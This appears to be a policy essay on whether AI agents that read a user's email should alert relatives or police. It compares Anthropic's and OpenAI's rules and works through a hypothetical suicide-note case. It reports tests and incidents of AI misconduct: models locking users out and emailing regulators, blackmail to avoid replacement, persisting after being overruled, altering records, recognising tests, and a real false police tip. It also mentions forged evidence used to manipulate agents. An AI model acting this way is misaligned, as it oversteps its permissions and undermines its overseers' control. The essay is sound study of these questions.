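| Stop | Bring work that nobody is watching to an orderly close, or get a person's attention | Tell the user that the work has stopped and, where it applies, why |

An agent that refuses a task without saying so can itself cause harm, because the user still believes the work is under way. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks being open about holding back is a good rule for people too.

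The constitution tentatively restricts when Claude may report a user to outsiders. If someone with the authority to do so has set up a channel for reporting a concern, Claude may use it. Without such permission, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to basically rule out whistleblowing for now, even for severe misconduct. They accept that it could be justified in principle once Claude had exhausted other options, but they argue that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could be very harmful, and that society has no arrangements for receiving such reports from an AI. They admit that the rule may sometimes make Claude behave worse than an exemplary human professional would.

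OpenAI sets a firmer rule, under which a model may pursue only the goals its instructions give it. The Model Spec lists whistleblowing and vigilantism among the goals it must not adopt. In a chat, the model should address possible harm by talking to the user. During a task, it should not act outside the task's scope to prevent harm. OpenAI worries that an imperfectly trained model would act on its own idea of the general good. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the practical side of the same concern, which is that an agent has to fill in details its instructions leave out while keeping its effects on the world under control.

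The two companies could disagree later. If Claude became very good at judging evidence, one of Anthropic's reasons would no longer apply. OpenAI's reason still would, because it concerns whose goals the model serves rather than how well it judges evidence.

### Emails to the regulator

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the model contacted the authorities without being asked. The tests gave it a fictional job, access to a computer, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and instructions that included a phrase such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". Under those conditions, it frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to the press and law enforcement. In one test, it worked for an invented drug company, found evidence that managers were falsifying a clinical trial, and emailed the American drug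 regulator.

Anthropic warned that this behaviour could go wrong if an agent had incomplete or misleading information, and advised customers to be careful with instructions that encourage bold action. Other researchers got similar results with Claude and other companies' models. When writing *Whistle-Blowing Models*, O'Reilly knew of no cases outside research.

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Kushal Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that how often agents reported suspected misconduct without being asked depended heavily on the setup. Rates varied widely between model families. Telling the agent to act morally raised them substantially, while a more complicated task lowered them, as did extra tools and a detailed workflow that gave the agent something else to do. An operator can therefore reduce unprompted reporting without retraining the model by giving the agent an obvious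 way to raise concerns.

In tests with Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, researchers wrote some scenarios in which a company was secretly doing something harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Some models still tried to report the company. They seem to have been responding more to signs of wrongdoing, such as a cover-up and an incriminating memo, than to any harm. The same weakness would matter a great deal with suicide notes, because a short story about a suicide can closely resemble a real note.

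Later models are hard to compare with earlier ones, partly because they recognise the tests. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a separate 2025 study, put models in situations where they could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it stated that it was being tested. In October 2025, Anthropic didn't publish full results on these scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often remarked that they looked staged, according to its system card, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. A low rate of unprompted reporting in a staged test could likewise mean that the model recognised the test.

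The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported a newer test in July. In the simulation, Anthropic was about to launch a model that appeared to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the problem, and a fictional version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, looked at the evidence and rejected it. Claude kept raising the alarm and helped an employee blow the whistle. Helping someone who has decided to report a problem is much milder than reporting it directly, because that person can still change their mind. But under the constitution, Claude is supposed to respect the final decision of whoever is in charge, and its objections should aim mainly at avoiding wrongdoing itself, much less at steering what others do. Anthropic has also published case studies of agents in simulated workplaces that altered records, hid a code change, or coached a human colleague to act for them. Through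 such coaching, an agent without an email account could still get a message out.

All of these are constructed situations, so they can show what a model is able to do, but not how often an agent handling ordinary mail would do it.

### The Philadelphia tip

The best-documented message from an AI agent to a real police force was sent by accident. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one page, on a Philadelphia police site called PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, had a form for tips about an unsolved killing, and the model filled it in.

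The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street where the killing happened, but the page contained no description of a suspect. The model also asked the police to get in touch, although it had left the name and contact fields blank (Prokerala, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026).

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions usually has gaps like this, so it would have been safer to list the few kinds of form the model could submit.

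| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 18 July | The model submits the tip, and the site marks it as spam |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police |
| 8 October | The company and the police meet |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report, and the police make a statement |

The tip never reached the centre that vets such information, and the police found no sign of a breach. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the department still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" and reminded Anthropic that unsolved cases involve grieving families. Detection took 72 days, and the company took another nine to notify the police.

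Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among several kinds of incident, including some in which Claude got round data access restrictions or exploited basic software flaws. Anthropic judged that all of them had minimal real-world effects and attributed most to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. The company briefed the White House, notified the government agencies involved, shut down the test that had produced the tip and added a validation step for future ones. It is also changing how it trains Claude, and has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. The suspension does not cover agents that customers run.

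The incident is poor evidence about how an agent would behave on finding a real emergency, because the model was not trying to protect anyone, but it is better evidence about oversight. Anthropic ran the test on its own model and still took ten weeks to notice that the model had written to the police about a murder. If an agent wrongly told Neil's sister that he was suicidal, the operator might be just as slow to find out.

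The spam filter protected the police from a false tip, but a true tip sent anonymously from an unknown machine would probably look much the same. An agent that wrote to the police about a real danger might achieve nothing and have no way of knowing.

### The case for acting alone

Sometimes an agent will have more information about the danger than the user's family does. Sophie Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, wrote in The New York Times in 2025 that Sophie had told her parents she was suicidal but played down how severe it was. She was more open with ChatGPT. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, an agent with access to her email would have had the addresses it needed to alert her parents.

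An agent could also write to somebody in seconds, while human review can take an hour that Neil may not have at 1:15.

If a human assistant hired to sort Neil's post found a suicide note on his desk and went back to sorting, most people would be appalled. Even soft paternalists would support a phone call to his sister. Under a rule that forbids such calls in every case, someone will eventually die whom a call would have saved. Anthropic comes close to conceding this when it admits that its rule can fall short of good professional conduct.

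### The case against

The human assistant can look around the flat, knock on the bedroom door, ring a colleague, or remember that Neil is writing a play. An agent often sees a single document and can't check who wrote it or why. Askell and colleagues cite this lack of information as a reason for Claude to be unusually cautious when the stakes are high.

Other people can also plant the evidence. The Model Spec warns that third parties can mislead an agent, for example with malicious instructions hidden in a website. Anyone can send Neil an email, and an agent that reads his inbox will read it. If agents were known to contact relatives or the police when they find signs of danger, a vindictive former partner could forge those signs and have the police sent to Neil's door without calling them. An agent that cannot contact relatives or the police is a much less useful target.

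Scale also matters, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistake. Suppose a popular school exercise asks pupils to write a farewell letter from a character in a tragedy, and 100,000 of them save it in their email. If human assistants each had a 1% chance of mistaking the letter for a real one, they would make about 1,000 mistakes over a period of weeks, and the first few would warn the other assistants. A model that misreads the exercise may misread nearly all 100,000 letters, and its messages could reach parents that same afternoon.

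Finally, the legal status of an AI agent's report is unsettled. A therapist in California has a duty under *Tarasoff* and is answerable for how she carries it out, but an agent has no professional licence that could be revoked. If its message to a relative led to a violent row or a needless police visit, a court would have to decide whether responsibility lay with the user, the company that deployed the agent or the company that trained it. Police forces, as Philadelphia's showed, also have no agreed way to receive such a message or to ask the sender a question.

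For now, these objections are strong enough to justify the ban on agents contacting outsiders without permission. An exception for extreme emergencies would depend on the agent recognising one, and the models that reported clean water were presumably reacting to something that looked extreme. Even 988 counsellors should ideally get a supervisor's approval before sending emergency services without the caller's consent.

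But forbidding an agent to contact outsiders makes sense only if it can report problems to someone inside the company. A company with nobody on duty to receive those reports has chosen in advance not to act on them.

### A letter in the drafts folder

Suppose Neil uses an agent to manage his email. Late one evening he asks it to clear out his drafts folder and leaves it running. At two in the morning, it opens a letter to his sister that he edited twenty minutes earlier. In it he tells her that none of this is her fault and explains where to find his will.

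The agent should first stop clearing the folder. Deleting the letter would destroy something he may want back, and sending it would be far worse. Neither company's rules would require the agent to ignore what it has read.

| | Ask Neil | Hand over to human reviewers | Write to his sister |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Immediate, if he is looking at a screen | Up to an hour or more, if anybody is on duty | Immediate to send, but she is probably asleep |
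| Who learns of it | Nobody new | Strangers, who would have to read at least part of the letter | The person he was writing to |
| If the letter is fiction or a false alarm | He explains, and the agent goes back to work | The reviewers may see this from the context | She has a terrible night, and he may never trust the agent again |
| If he is in danger | He may answer, deny it or not reply | They can judge the case and use any contact he has named | She may reach him in time, or not know what to do |
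| Permission | He let the agent read his drafts | At best, the terms of service | None, unless he gave it earlier |

The agent should ask him first. It could write: "I found a letter to your sister that reads like a goodbye. Are you thinking of killing yourself tonight?" It should include an emergency number and a helpline with the question, because there may not be a second message, and send it however it is most likely to reach him, including as a phone notification.

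In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 letters of this kind come from people in danger that night, and the agent asks every writer the question. Of the 900 who are safe, 630 explain themselves within ten minutes. Of the 100 in danger, 50 say so, 40 don't reply and 10 claim that it's a short story. If the agent passes on everyone who said yes or didn't reply, reviewers get 360 cases, of which 90 are real. That is one in four, compared with one in ten of the original letters. Writing to a relative in every case without asking first would have alarmed 900 families unnecessarily. Reviewers would still miss the ten people who lied, so the agent should give everyone the helpline number.

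If Neil doesn't reply, the agent should hand the case over after a few minutes and tell him so. The constitution provides for a designated channel, which the operator can set up and authorise the agent to use. But the operator may be Neil's employer rather than a company with a safety team. A report to the operator could then tell his boss that he is suicidal, which he might mind more than anything his sister could learn. An agent in a work account therefore needs a route that bypasses his managers.

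Writing to Neil's sister unasked is the hardest step to judge. She is the person he chose to write to, and she would almost certainly want to know. The Model Spec excludes it, because a message to her lies outside the task of tidying a folder. The constitution is less direct, since being suicidal is not misconduct and telling his sister is hardly whistleblowing. Under it, though, Claude should avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for would prohibit if asked. Neil would probably prohibit this one tonight, though he might have asked for it on Sunday afternoon, when he was sober.

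So on Sunday the agent, or the company that built it, should ask him, "If I find something that suggests your life is in danger and I can't reach you, is there anybody I should tell?" Anyone who gives an agent access to their email already has to answer questions about which folders it can open and whether it can send messages, and this question can be added to those. If he names his sister, the agent can write to her at 2:10 on his instructions. An email may not wake her, so they should also ask for a phone number that will ring at night.

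If he named nobody, no reviewer is on duty and he still isn't answering, the agent can only repeat its question by another route and keep the letter safe. Both companies' rules allow nothing more, even though he may be dying. A company can avoid this situation by not letting its agent work unattended in people's private mail until someone is on duty to take its reports.
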